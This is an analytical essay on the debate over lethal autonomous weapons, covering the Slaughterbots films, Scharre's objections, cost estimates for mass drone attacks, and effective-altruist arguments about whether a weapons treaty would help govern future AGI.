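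The Future of Life Institute's website presents its statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, which had 134,015 signatures by 2026, separately from the letter on weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this kind of separation can leave questions that concern both subjects unexamined. For example, the signatories of the 2015 letter warned of a military AI arms race, and many of them also feared that someone would build a superintelligence carelessly, but they did not ask whether the race would make that more likely.

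## What did Slaughterbots argue, and did its critics answer it?

In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists two years after the open letter, Russell told Crowder (2017) about a meeting with a very senior official at the US Department of Defense. The official had assured him "with a straight face" that, according to the department's experts, autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell was worried about something else. He thought that if this official didn't know what it was, probably nobody did, and that a short film might explain it better than another talk. *Slaughterbots*, which lasts 7 minutes and 47 seconds, came out in November 2017.

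### The film

Russell wrote a one-page outline, but little of it survived. Space Digital, a British film and effects company, developed the script and made the film, and FLI paid for it.

The film has two storylines. In the first, the chief executive of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. It dodges his attempts to catch it, then flies at a mannequin and blows open its head. He calls nuclear weapons obsolete and says that a plane can release thousands of these drones, and that a $25 million order is enough to kill half a city, "the bad half".

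In the second storyline, attackers who are never identified use such drones to kill members of the US Congress and then university students in several countries. They choose the students by their political activity on social media. Russell appears at the end to say that the technologies already exist and that there is still time to prevent this future.

All the drones in Slaughterbots are computer-generated, but Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that many of his colleagues in AI thought the chief executive's presentation was real. The explosive, however, was realistic. In April 2018 a Swiss government centre for drones and robotics set off a three-gram shaped charge against a model of a head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving.

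FLI released the film on the eve of the CCW's first formal meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons. Russell screened it in Geneva on 13 November, the meeting's opening day, at an event the Campaign organised. The Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### Weapons that need no supervision

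Russell wanted the film to show how autonomy turns a small weapon into a weapon of mass destruction. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same task as often as necessary, and the company can buy more computers as needed. If machines can also decide to kill, he said, "you can have as much death as you want".

Without pilots, the size of an attack depends only on how many drones someone can buy and release. Russell recognised that autonomy adds little to a small attack, since someone with a few dozen drones might as well hire pilots, who for now would do the job better. An attacker who wants to use tens of thousands of drones needs autonomy.

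He thought such weapons might be more tempting to use than nuclear ones. They don't destroy buildings or leave radiation, and they can target one group of people. An attacker could also escalate from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious threshold.

Russell's appeal to national self-interest had a precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and would spread widely. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that the weapons would make the country less safe and renounced them in 1969.

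No machine in *Slaughterbots* disobeys or malfunctions. An organisation founded to prevent existential risks paid for the film, but nothing in it resembles the control problem, and the killers could use perfectly aligned drones just as effectively.

### Why Russell called the focus on accidents a mistake

Russell called the focus on accidental targeting a "strategic mistake", and explained why in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021). Software keeps getting better at telling targets apart, so accidents should become rarer, and people who want the weapons can then argue, as Ackerman had, that there is a moral duty to develop them. The American and British delegations in Geneva were already making a version of that argument. Better software does not reduce the danger of mass killing, because someone who wants to murder every member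 of an ethnic group has more use for a drone that can recognise them than for one that fires at random.

Russell's criticism applies best to the legal argument in *Losing Humanity*. It does not apply to the Campaign's moral objection or Article 36's demand for human judgment on each attack, since neither depends on how well a machine aims.

Accidents also matter more as the number of drones grows. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons who took part in the same podcast, pointed out that even a very low error rate could mean many mistakes among 10,000 drones. At one error in a thousand, ten drones would attack the wrong target. The result could be worse in a true swarm, where drones share information, because one drone might mistake a bus for a tank and pass the mistake on to all the others. Kallenborn also worried that many drones following simple rules might together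 behave in ways nobody expected, as birds do in a flock. An army that bought the weapons for lawful purposes could still cause a massacre by accident.

### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre of CNAS, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive, published the best-known criticism of the film in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it very effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. What he doubted was that people would use it as the film imagines. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), itself an argument against a ban, quotes the four assumptions that he found questionable or "completely fanciful":

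- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- There are no effective defences against them.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists are able to launch large, coordinated attacks.

Russell and three FLI colleagues, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, replied in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018, and Scharre answered them in February.

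Scharre and Russell's group disagreed most about the first assumption. Russell and his colleagues wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also repeated the story about Skynet as evidence that even officials in charge of such weapons did not understand the risk. They were arguing about what someone could do with the weapons, while Scharre was asking whether any government would want to build them for mass destruction. That intent might not be necessary, since a government could buy huge numbers of small drones to fight soldiers and a later ruler could turn them on civilians.

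Scharre wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to "shoot down, jam, fry, hack, ensnare" small drones. He said even chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. The filmmakers had anticipated this by including larger drones that blast holes in walls for the small ones to fly through. Scharre replied that defenders could build several layers of defence.

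Russell had told Crowder earlier that month that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down drones one at a time, but apparently only fairly large ones, and only after holding the beam on them for quite a while. He thought engineers could protect drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly drones might fight off a swarm, but they would have to be waiting almost everywhere an attack might come. Scharre's answer is convincing for an airbase or a parliament, where guards can prepare, but less so for a whole city, where the attacker can choose an unprotected street.

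Scharre trusted governments to keep military weapons away from terrorists, but not to stop terrorists from building crude autonomous weapons out of hobby drones. He wrote that a ban would not help because the technology was already too common. Russell and his colleagues replied that history did not support the claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. In his interview with Crowder, Russell gave the example of chemical weapons. Anyone can find recipes for them online, but the treaty against them keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who their customers are and report large orders. According to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), two expert speakers at the November meeting also thought states could verify a ban on autonomous weapons this way.

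The two sides were talking about different numbers of drones. Scharre was probably right that no treaty would stop someone from adapting a dozen hobby drones, and Russell did not claim that one would. But mass killing on the scale shown in the film would take many thousands of drones, probably made in a factory, and a treaty could make such a factory much harder to run.

By the time Scharre wrote his answer, non-state groups had launched 13 homemade drones at a Russian airbase in Syria and attacked a Saudi oil tanker in the Red Sea with three remote-controlled boats. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted more such attacks, with more drones, more autonomy and eventually swarming. He still thought it unlikely that such groups could launch enough drones to reasonably be called weapons of mass destruction.

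Scharre also noted that a ban might not cover the weapons in the film, since they are "fairly discriminate". That depends on the treaty, because one that prohibited only weapons unable to tell civilians from combatants might well not cover them, while one that required a person to decide on each attack would. Scharre's point therefore supports Russell's complaint about the focus on accidents, since a treaty written to prevent accidents could permit the drones that Russell feared most.

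Scharre concluded that people can agree on what is technically possible and still disagree about what will happen, because they expect different things from politics and institutions. He was right about this dispute, since an engineer could show that a drone works without showing whether any government would order a million of them.

Peter Lee, who studies the ethics of war at the University of Portsmouth, asked in The Conversation why anyone would bother with such an expensive weapon. In Rwanda in 1994, killers murdered 850,000 people in three months, mostly with machetes and garden tools, and terrorists in Europe had killed dozens with ordinary vehicles. But the Rwandan genocide required a great many people who were willing to kill, and Russell feared that a murderer would no longer need them. Steve Wright, a member of ICRAC who debated Lee, defended the film as a "wake-up call" rather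 than a realistic forecast, and expected small arms to remain the main tools of political violence for some time.

### What would a mass attack cost?

Lee thought the drones would be "hugely costly" to develop for mass use. About three years after the film, Aguirre estimated in an EA Forum post, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, that the drones would be very cheap.

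Aguirre imagined a drone made from a tiny aircraft, a bullet and the parts of a smartphone, and thought a factory might eventually produce it for $100. If half the drones killed someone, each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled this to cover delivery, which gave $400 a death and $40 million for 100,000 deaths. For comparison, he estimated that a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon would kill about 200,000 people in San Francisco and injure 400,000. A warhead costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions for development. At $100 million, it would cost $500 a death, so the drones would be about as cheap to use and much cheaper to develop.

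The result depends heavily on the drones' price and success rate. The first row below is Aguirre's estimate. The others keep his doubling for delivery but assume a drone ten times as expensive, a success rate one-tenth as high, or both.

| Price of a drone | Share that kill someone | Cost per death | Drones for 100,000 deaths | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 50% | $400 | 200,000 | $40 million |
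| $1,000 | 50% | $4,000 | 200,000 | $400 million |
| $100 | 5% | $4,000 | 2 million | $400 million |
| $1,000 | 5% | $40,000 | 2 million | $4 billion |

Bogosian, who had argued on the same forum against working for a ban, gave reasons to doubt both of Aguirre's figures. He wrote that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, while consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost several hundred or several thousand dollars. From a single shipping container, drones with a range of 100 metres could reach an area of about 0.03 square kilometres, while those with a range of eight kilometres could reach about 200. Bogosian may have underestimated the range of cheap drones, since a toy drone's advertised range often depends on its radio link, which an autonomous drone would not need. But carrying explosives, cameras and a computer would drain the battery faster.

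He also expected few of the drones to find a victim. At 20 kilometres an hour, they would need half an hour to reach people ten kilometres away. The first explosions would be loud, and warnings would spread by phone and social media. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and the rest could take shelter until the batteries ran out. An attacker could release the drones from several places at once, but would then have to coordinate them. If such attacks became a known danger, cities could put light covers over pavements or install devices that shoot drones down, and people could carry helmets, umbrellas or cricket bats.

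Bogosian also doubted that terrorists could manufacture hundreds of thousands of killer drones, or that an army would build drones for mass murder and then lose them to terrorists.

Aguirre called this analysis highly speculative. He thought Bogosian was assuming that defences would improve while the weapons hardly did, and that somebody would be willing to protect every place where people gather. Even then, he argued, the defences and the fear would be a heavy burden. Bogosian replied that anyone who imagines better weapons should also imagine better defences. Aguirre agreed with Bogosian that small states were a far greater risk than terrorist groups for attacks that kill more than a thousand people. But he pointed out that companies in Turkey and China were already exporting drones to regions at war, and that states sometimes pass weapons on to armed groups, as Syria had done with Hezbollah.

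Bogosian's objections suggest that $40 million is a best case for the attacker, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could not afford the attack. Many states could afford even $4 billion, the highest figure in the table, though an ordinary terrorist group could not. A state willing to spend that much would have other ways to kill 100,000 people, but few that could select individual victims and leave the city intact.

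### What has happened since

In 2017 the Turkish company STM revealed the Kargu, a multi-rotor drone. The Kargu-2 is about the size of a dinner plate, flies at up to 90 miles an hour and carries three pounds of explosives. According to Russell in the podcast, STM's advertising promised autonomous attacks and face recognition. He believed that in the Libya attacks, which UN investigators described in 2021, somebody had deliberately used autonomous weapons against fighters already in full retreat.

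Nobody has confirmed that the drones chose their own targets, and outsiders can hardly ever prove that no person was involved, as Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) notes. The same uncertainty applies to Ukraine, where the Ukrainian company Saker announced in October 2023 that its drones were attacking without human oversight. A year later Undark reported that autonomous drones in Ukraine could target people but that, for the moment, a person still directed them to.

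The war has given both sides a strong reason to remove that person, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that needs no pilot doesn't depend on that link. Kallenborn had predicted in 2021 that jamming would push armies towards autonomy. Scharre later told 80,000 Hours that autonomy in weapons advances in small steps, much as it does in cars, so there may never be a clear moment when the first "killer robot" arrives.

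In 2025, dozens of small explosive drones flew out from under the false roof of a trailer near a Russian airbase and badly damaged or destroyed dozens of aircraft. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal on terrorism, opens with this attack and warns that extremist groups might copy the methods used in Ukraine because they are cheap and put the attacker at little risk. Russell's idea of delivering drones in a shipping container no longer sounds far-fetched. But by Russell's own account, human pilots are good enough for an attack with dozens of drones, so this one does not show that anyone can launch hundreds of thousands.

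The war has also produced defences. CTC Sentinel lists jamming, physical barriers, guns and missiles, and drones that attack other drones. Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire turned out to be reasonable, although the attack on the Russian airbase shows that an attack from an unexpected direction can still succeed.

Swarms have developed more slowly than single autonomous drones. Scharre, an early enthusiast, predicted in 2014 that future armies would fight with self-directed swarms. In early 2021 India showed 75 supposedly autonomous drones at an army parade, but Kallenborn doubted how far they really cooperated. The Nation (2024) described self-directed swarms as something American strategists were proposing for future battlefields. According to CSIS, even in 2026 no army had drones that could carry out a whole attack by themselves.

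Production may be moving faster. Undark reported in 2024 that the American company Anduril planned to mass-produce autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to deploy thousands of cheap autonomous systems. These weapons are much larger than the drones in the film, and their buyers want them for fighting other armies. But the plans show that governments will pay for autonomous weapons in large numbers, which is part of the first assumption Scharre questioned.

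The Russian ambassador's forecast of 25 or 30 years looks wrong, at least for a single drone that can find and attack a person. Russell told Crowder that a wartime crash programme could produce weapons like those in the film in less than two years. His estimate is harder to judge, because no country is known to have tried. Nine years later, nobody has used tiny drones to massacre people in a city, and Scharre would have expected this. Bogosian made a similar observation in 2020 and concluded that the weapons were probably not so easy to make or so useful. Aguirre replied that there had been no full-scale nuclear war either, and nobody took this as proof that there was no risk of one.

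### The Campaign and the sequel

The film brought the Campaign publicity. Wareham called it "central in generating a slew of media coverage" during the two weeks of meetings in Geneva, and it passed two million views online within weeks. Campaigners had spent years disowning the Terminator, and Russell recalled that news stories about autonomous weapons began to replace pictures of Terminators with stills from the film.

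Any effect on governments is harder to see. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda called for a ban during the first week, which brought the number of states in favour to 22. But Brazil and Iraq did so on the day of the screening, so they had presumably decided beforehand. The United States and Britain still thought it too early for a ban, and Israel pointed to the "futuristic nature" of the weapons. The states agreed to meet for ten days in 2018, and the Campaign described 2017 as a "lost year" for diplomacy.

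The Campaign showed the film at an event alongside its own arguments. Moyes presented a paper there on meaningful human control, and a speaker from Amnesty International discussed police use of autonomous weapons. Some people, including the editors who introduced Lee's debate with Wright, wrongly thought the Campaign had made the film.

The argument about mass destruction could also support a narrower treaty, which many campaigners would have disliked. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. They considered banning only small weapons, by setting a minimum weight and explosive charge. Russell compared this to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The proposed limits could prevent swarms like those in the film while letting the major powers keep autonomous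 tanks, submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this would be better than nothing, but worried that countries would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill.

The sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, came out on 30 November 2021, shortly before another CCW conference. By then the first film had more than 70 million views, according to Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021). The sequel includes mass executions at polling stations and robberies with killer robots, according to The Next Web (2021). Tegmark told the site he expected most such weapons to be used by and against civilians. If they cost no more than an AK-47, he said, drug cartels would prefer them, because the killer would no longer get caught.

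FLI also answered critics who had called the first film unrealistic. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, wrote that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield" since the film's release. This uses the term loosely, because although a drone like the Kargu-2 may have attacked people autonomously, it is far larger than the drones in the film, and the reported attacks in Libya did not resemble a mass killing by a swarm.

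The sequel's proposed remedy came from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wanted a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. That ban would be broader than the compromise discussed in Boston because it would cover large weapons as well as small ones, but it would still allow machines that attack only vehicles or missiles. FLI asked viewers to sign an Amnesty petition and invited Moyes to discuss the film with Russell, Tegmark and a lawyer from the Red Cross.

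In 2022 the Campaign released a film of its own, *Immoral Code*. According to Human Rights Watch (2022), the 23-minute documentary is about how people's upbringing, values and beliefs shape their decisions, and the ethical and legal problems of letting a machine make life-and-death decisions. The Campaign was still making the moral case, though Russell had doubted it would persuade governments.

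## Should people worried about extinction have worked on autonomous weapons?

The debate over whether people mainly concerned about human extinction should spend their own time on autonomous weapons continued after *Slaughterbots*. Bogosian told effective altruists in August 2017, three months before the film, that they should not, and made the case at greater length in 2019. Aguirre answered for FLI in November 2020, and readers argued with him in the comments.

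### Bogosian's case for leaving the weapons alone

Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit, and he disclosed that he was starting a research proposal for the US Army when he wrote his first post. He spent little time on the objection that it is inherently wrong for a machine to kill, because he assumed most of his readers were consequentialists, who judge an act by its results. *On AI weapons* (2019), which he published under the username kbog, borrows a reply from the law professor Ken Anderson. Anderson imagined an official explaining to someone killed in a war that a more accurate autonomous weapon would have spared him but offended his human dignity. The reply works only if the machine is more accurate, which Arkin and Sharkey had been debating for years.

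The campaigners also feared that courts could not hold anyone responsible when a machine killed unlawfully. Bogosian answered by describing, from experience, how an army fires artillery. An officer tells an observer to request support, a fire direction centre checks that the shells will not hit civilians or friendly troops, and a gun crew carries out the order. Each person does a small job, and nobody stops to consider whether the killing is right. If innocent people die, the army often blames the commander whose procedures were faulty, and Bogosian thought it could blame an engineer or programmer in the same way.

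In 2019 Bogosian listed other people an army could punish, including the officer who used the weapon, the maintenance crew, the officials who bought it and the manufacturer. A reader objected that the International Criminal Court has a poor record of bringing war criminals to justice, and that the cluster bombing of Laos had led to no major trials. Bogosian replied that if people already escape punishment, autonomous weapons can hardly make things worse. His list shows that an army could always find someone to blame, but he accepted that this person might be a scapegoat. Blaming a scapegoat would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

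Another worry was that governments would go to war more often if their own soldiers no longer died. Bogosian calculated how much more common wars would have to become for total deaths to rise. If half the people who die in wars are civilians, and both sides replace all their soldiers with machines, each war kills half as many people, so the number of wars would have to more than double. If three-quarters of the dead are civilians, an increase of more than a third would be enough. He collected estimates for recent wars, in which the civilian share ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Falklands to between 73 and 84 per cent in Kosovo. He assumed 50 per cent for future wars and thought it very unlikely that automation would double their number.

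The result is very different if only one side has the machines. By the figures Bogosian gave, the Iraq War killed about 4,800 coalition troops, 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians. Replacing only the coalition's troops with machines would have reduced deaths by about 3 per cent, and an increase of less than 4 per cent in the number of such wars would cancel that benefit. Bogosian agreed that the worry made more sense for wars like this one. But he doubted that fewer Western interventions would be better, because he thought that efforts to stabilise a country after an invasion did good at least half the time. A reader who disagreed with that judgment about foreign policy would have no reason to accept his conclusion about the weapons.

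Bogosian also saw a benefit for AI safety. Armies generally build equipment to higher standards than civilian companies do, and ethics panels and international watchdogs would watch any machine designed to kill. Methods for making such machines reliable could then spread to other kinds of AI. He wanted safety researchers to help with that work instead of pursuing what he called a "foolhardy dream" of a ban.

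He cited the Phalanx gun, which had killed two people in accidents, as evidence for his view of military automation. Hand-operated guns would have needed more sailors, and he estimated that two or three of these extra sailors would have died in the attacks and collisions that struck four ships carrying the Phalanx. The difference is too small to mean much. The Phalanx also shoots at missiles over the sea, so its record is little evidence about machines that have to recognise a civilian.

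One reader of the 2017 post thought military interest might harm AI safety, since states would find it harder to share information about AI as it became more important to their armies. Bogosian replied that civilian research would stay open, and that secrecy about warship designs does not make cruise liners less safe. He also cited a mathematical model that Bostrom had helped develop, in which a race to build AI is safer when the competitors are unsure of one another's abilities. But in 2019 he granted that an arms race would probably increase the risk of misaligned AGI, a large concession to readers who feared that above all else. He weighed this risk against the good that faster progress in AI might do.

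Finally, he thought the campaign itself did harm. Employee protests had led Google to abandon Project Maven, which used AI to provide targeting data for strikes under human oversight. Such protests happened mainly in Western democracies, so he expected them to weaken those countries against China and Russia, which would then have less reason to agree to a ban. He advised anyone who still opposed autonomous weapons to work directly for a treaty instead of stirring up hostility to the weapons in the West.

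Other effective altruists disagreed. In the same month as Bogosian's first post, Zach Freitas-Groff asked on his blog, *Does AI Safety (and the Effective Altruist Technocracy) Need More of a Grassroots?* Books like *Superintelligence* had persuaded him that AGI was one of the most pressing problems in the world. If an AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he reasoned, keeping lethal weapons away from it was "a really, really big deal". A reader warned that a public movement might turn AI researchers against the people who worried about safety. Freitas-Groff was not convinced, but he thought it might be wise to support groups like the Campaign before starting a mass movement about AGI.

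### Aguirre's case for a treaty

On 11 November 2020 Aguirre published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a website where many people discuss AI risk. The post contains his estimate of $400 a death for an attack by small drones. Aguirre had the impression that many effective altruists were sceptical about the issue, but wrote that he had never seen their argument set out in detail. He found Bogosian's posts only after finishing his own.

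He presented a treaty on autonomous weapons as practice for governing AGI. With both technologies, rivals who fear coming second have a reason to neglect safety, secrecy is likely, governments will probably be involved, and people may be unable to predict or control what they have built. He added that early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent and later versions because they are competent. Sharkey had warned about the first danger for years, and Bostrom about the second.

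Aguirre doubted that the institutions needed to govern AGI would appear without earlier groundwork. Bodies that already dealt with AI, such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tended to leave out military questions because that made agreement easier. As a result, they got no practice in handling the rivalries that could make a race for AGI most dangerous. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them and few companies yet made money from them. In one European poll, 73 per cent of people supported a treaty, though the Campaign had commissioned the poll and Aguirre assumed that most people knew little about the subject.

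Aguirre had in mind a narrower treaty than a general ban. States would prohibit certain well-defined weapons, starting with small drones for killing people, which major powers had little military need for. They would probably leave defences against missiles alone and negotiate about everything in between. Rules on tracking, export and human control could cover the weapons that remained legal. Aguirre also called it "a deep moral error" to let machines decide to take a human life, so he shared the Campaign's main objection. But he told readers who were comparing expected benefits and harms that this was not the most important consideration.

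Aguirre's greatest fear was a war between major powers. A commander wants to know what an autonomous weapon will do, but an enemy who can also predict it can exploit it. Armies would therefore want weapons that improvise and that react faster than the other side's. Aguirre expected these machines to respond to each other unpredictably and too fast for anyone to intervene. An army that slowed its machines down so that people could stop a conflict from escalating would put itself at a disadvantage.

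One reader questioned the first step of this argument by comparing weapons to secure computer systems. Engineers who cannot explain what their own system does have probably left a weakness an attacker can find, so a system should be predictable to its owners. Engineers can keep a few things random and secret, such as a password or key, without making the rest unpredictable. This is a good reply about the design of a single weapon, but it does not address the pressure to react faster than the enemy.

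### The arithmetic of a small change in risk

Aguirre tried to show that even a slight increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh the lives of all the soldiers whom machines might replace. Suppose that N soldiers would die in a conventional war, and that there is a probability Pn of the war turning into a nuclear war that kills M people. The expected number of deaths is N + PnM. If machines do the fighting, no soldiers die in the conventional war, but the probability of nuclear war changes to Pa, so the expected number of deaths is PaM. Using machines therefore changes expected deaths by:

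(Pa − Pn)M − N

If the result is positive, the machines cause more deaths than they prevent. Aguirre's post mistakenly gives the difference as (Pa − Pn)(M − N). By that formula, machines would be worse if they raised the risk at all, but by the correct one they are worse only if they raise it by more than N/M.

The mistake does not affect his conclusion, because N divided by M is tiny. If 50,000 soldiers would die in the conventional war and a billion people in a nuclear one, an increase of 0.005 percentage points in the chance of nuclear war is enough to cancel the lives saved. That is one extra nuclear war for every 20,000 conventional wars.

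Aguirre also estimated how many deaths autonomous weapons could cause over the next few decades by making nuclear war more likely. A large nuclear war would probably kill between one and seven billion people in its first year, and published estimates of its probability ranged from about 0.5 to 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that probability by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 per cent, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and about 140 million.

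Bogosian replied by estimating the benefit. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut that by a quarter, it would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years. He acknowledged that an increase of a tenth in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh this benefit, but he thought it was too pessimistic to assume an increase that large. The table shows how small the increase would have to be for the 650,000 lives saved to outweigh it. The middle row uses figures that Bogosian suggested as averages.

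| Probability of nuclear war | Deaths in such a war | Expected deaths if the probability rises by a tenth | Rise that cancels 650,000 lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 500,000 | 13% of its value |
| 10% | 4 billion | 40 million | 0.16% of its value |
| 20% | 7 billion | 140 million | 0.05% of its value |

The weapons could raise the risk noticeably and still save lives overall only on the lowest figures. But the same arithmetic would favour autonomous weapons if they made nuclear war even slightly less likely. Their effect on the risk therefore matters far more than how many soldiers they save, but no formula can determine whether they raise or lower it.

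Bogosian had given some reasons to expect a lower risk. A clash between machines may be easier to settle, because a government can pay compensation for a destroyed machine but not for a dead soldier. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Bogosian also thought that a country would be more reluctant to launch a surprise attack on machines that react instantly. He compared a sudden firefight between machines to a "flash crash", in which trading programs send share prices plunging within minutes, often without lasting damage to the economy.

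But the American aircraft was remotely piloted, so the incident shows an advantage of having no crew on board, not of letting a machine decide when to fire. Remote control can save soldiers' lives too, and most proposed treaties would allow it. The fairest comparison is therefore between autonomous and remotely controlled weapons, and by that comparison autonomy saves fewer additional lives, except where jamming makes remote control impossible. The danger of machines reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, however, comes from autonomy itself.

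Even Bogosian concluded in 2019 that escalation problems would probably get worse, although he thought the effect would be limited. In his replies to Aguirre, he recognised that the risk of nuclear escalation mattered much more than some of the direct effects he had counted. He still wanted someone to examine the arguments closely, because past predictions about new military technology had often been wrong. Aguirre saw that poor record as a reason for caution. He also cited Scharre, the best-known critic of *Slaughterbots*, who had concluded in his doctoral dissertation that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would probably make the world less stable.

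Aguirre had the stronger argument, since his opponent expected some increase in the risk and the table shows how small an increase would be enough. But neither had evidence from a confrontation between two countries with large numbers of autonomous weapons.

### The argument about goodwill and trust

On LessWrong, Aguirre's critics were more concerned about how a campaign would affect later attempts to govern AGI. Ben Pace and Oliver Habryka, who helped run the site, thanked him for explaining FLI's thinking but disagreed with it.

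Pace saw at least a 30 per cent chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from people doing science and engineering or building profitable services. He did not think treaties about warfare would suit that case. Aguirre agreed that a weapons treaty would be less useful as a precedent if companies developed AGI with little military involvement. Since nobody knew what would happen, he wanted to prepare for both possibilities.

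Pace was right about the companies, which have built the most capable models so far. But commercial development has not kept AI out of war. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, points out in *What happens when war gets automated?* (2026) that a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic centred on the company's policy against letting AI kill without human involvement. So a rule about weapons can matter even to a company that did not set out to build them.

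Pace also objected that requiring a person in the loop would change little if that person sat in an office and pressed "confirm" every time. This is a good objection to a weak treaty, but not to the stricter standard Article 36 wanted. Pace had a stronger point when he doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between autonomous weapons and others, and said FLI should have worked out a proposal before starting a campaign. Aguirre's post listed possible provisions but left the hardest cases to the negotiators.

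Pace also thought a bad treaty could do lasting harm. If governments imposed a costly and pointless rule on military AI, companies would expect more of the same and resist later rules that mattered more. Aguirre saw no reason to think that countries have a fixed supply of goodwill, and expected one agreement to make the next easier. He conceded that lawmakers sometimes have limited political capital, and that if he had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI would be more important. States have not concluded a treaty on autonomous weapons, so neither prediction has been properly tested.

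Habryka's main concern was trust. He thought FLI had assumed that some good law must be possible, and that its viral videos and strong rhetoric did not suggest a serious attempt to find out. Because FLI worked on both weapons and AGI, he feared that poor judgment about weapons would make governments and researchers less willing to listen to it about AGI. Aguirre had presented this connection as an opportunity, but Habryka thought it gave FLI more to lose.

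Bogosian had a different objection to the precedent. He wanted to prepare to develop AGI safely, not to ban it, and thought that prohibiting autonomous weapons would remove a chance to practise making such systems safe. Aguirre replied that missile defences and non-lethal machines would still offer plenty of practice. How strong Bogosian's objection is depends on what one wants to do about AGI. Since 2025 FLI has sought a prohibition on superintelligence, and for that purpose a treaty banning a kind of AI before it becomes widespread would be a very useful precedent.

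### Facts, and attitudes to regulation

Some of these disagreements were about facts, such as who would build AGI, whether the weapons would make escalation more likely, and whether one treaty makes another harder to get. Others were about government in general. Habryka believed that most regulation does more harm than good, and he compared FLI's writing to that of the environmental movement, which he thought had done great damage to the economy and science. Someone with that view would want unusually strong evidence before supporting any new rule.

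Aguirre answered that armies would have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI did, and that the only question was which one. He also rejected the comparison with rules for industry. Arms-control treaties mainly restrict what armies make and buy, and he pointed out that biotechnology had flourished under the Biological Weapons Convention. He told Bogosian that the convention was a better model than the landmine treaty. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which makes it an awkward model in another respect.

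His other example, the 1967 treaty on outer space, moved the argument away from weapons. Habryka had once spoken to legal experts about the treaty for the Future of Humanity Institute, and came away thinking that nobody knew what it meant and that it made owning anything in space nearly impossible. A defender of the treaty blamed later governments for failing to update it. Habryka replied that laws are reliably harder to abolish than to pass, so anyone who proposes one should take responsibility for what happens when it becomes outdated.

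They also differed over who had to prove their case. Habryka expected FLI to show that a treaty would do more good than harm. Aguirre thought that anyone who creates a new system for killing people has to show that it is lawful. Outside this community, *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), an article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, agrees with Habryka that the burden falls on campaigners, because they are asking governments to give up a technology that could transform warfare. It rejects the moral arguments for a ban but accepts that worries about international security, which Aguirre considered the most serious, point to a need for regulation.

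### Later versions of the argument

Aguirre's post persuaded some readers to take the question more seriously, though it did not win over the field. In January 2021 Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised research for people working on AI safety, published a review by a contributor named Nicholas. He agreed completely that a treaty would be good practice for governing AGI and that the weapons could cause a catastrophe. He was less sure that they would make war more likely, because they might put political leaders in personal danger and so make them less willing to start one. His biggest doubt was whether every country would sign, since a treaty might weaken those that did without slowing the others. Shah, who worked at DeepMind, was still uncertain but thought Aguirre had advanced the debate. A LessWrong reader who worked on technical AI safety also found the post fairly persuasive,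 but said it would not change their research because it raised no new technical problem to study.

In May 2022, Ruhl presented his report for Founders Pledge on the EA Forum as *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*. It combined Aguirre's fears with Bogosian's doubts about a ban. Ruhl called the weapons a "threat multiplier" that could make great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with AGI more likely. Founders Pledge recommended talks between the few states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with two of them, rather than a treaty open to every country. It also wanted donors to pay for research on nuclear stability and for confidence-building measures, practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other's actions.

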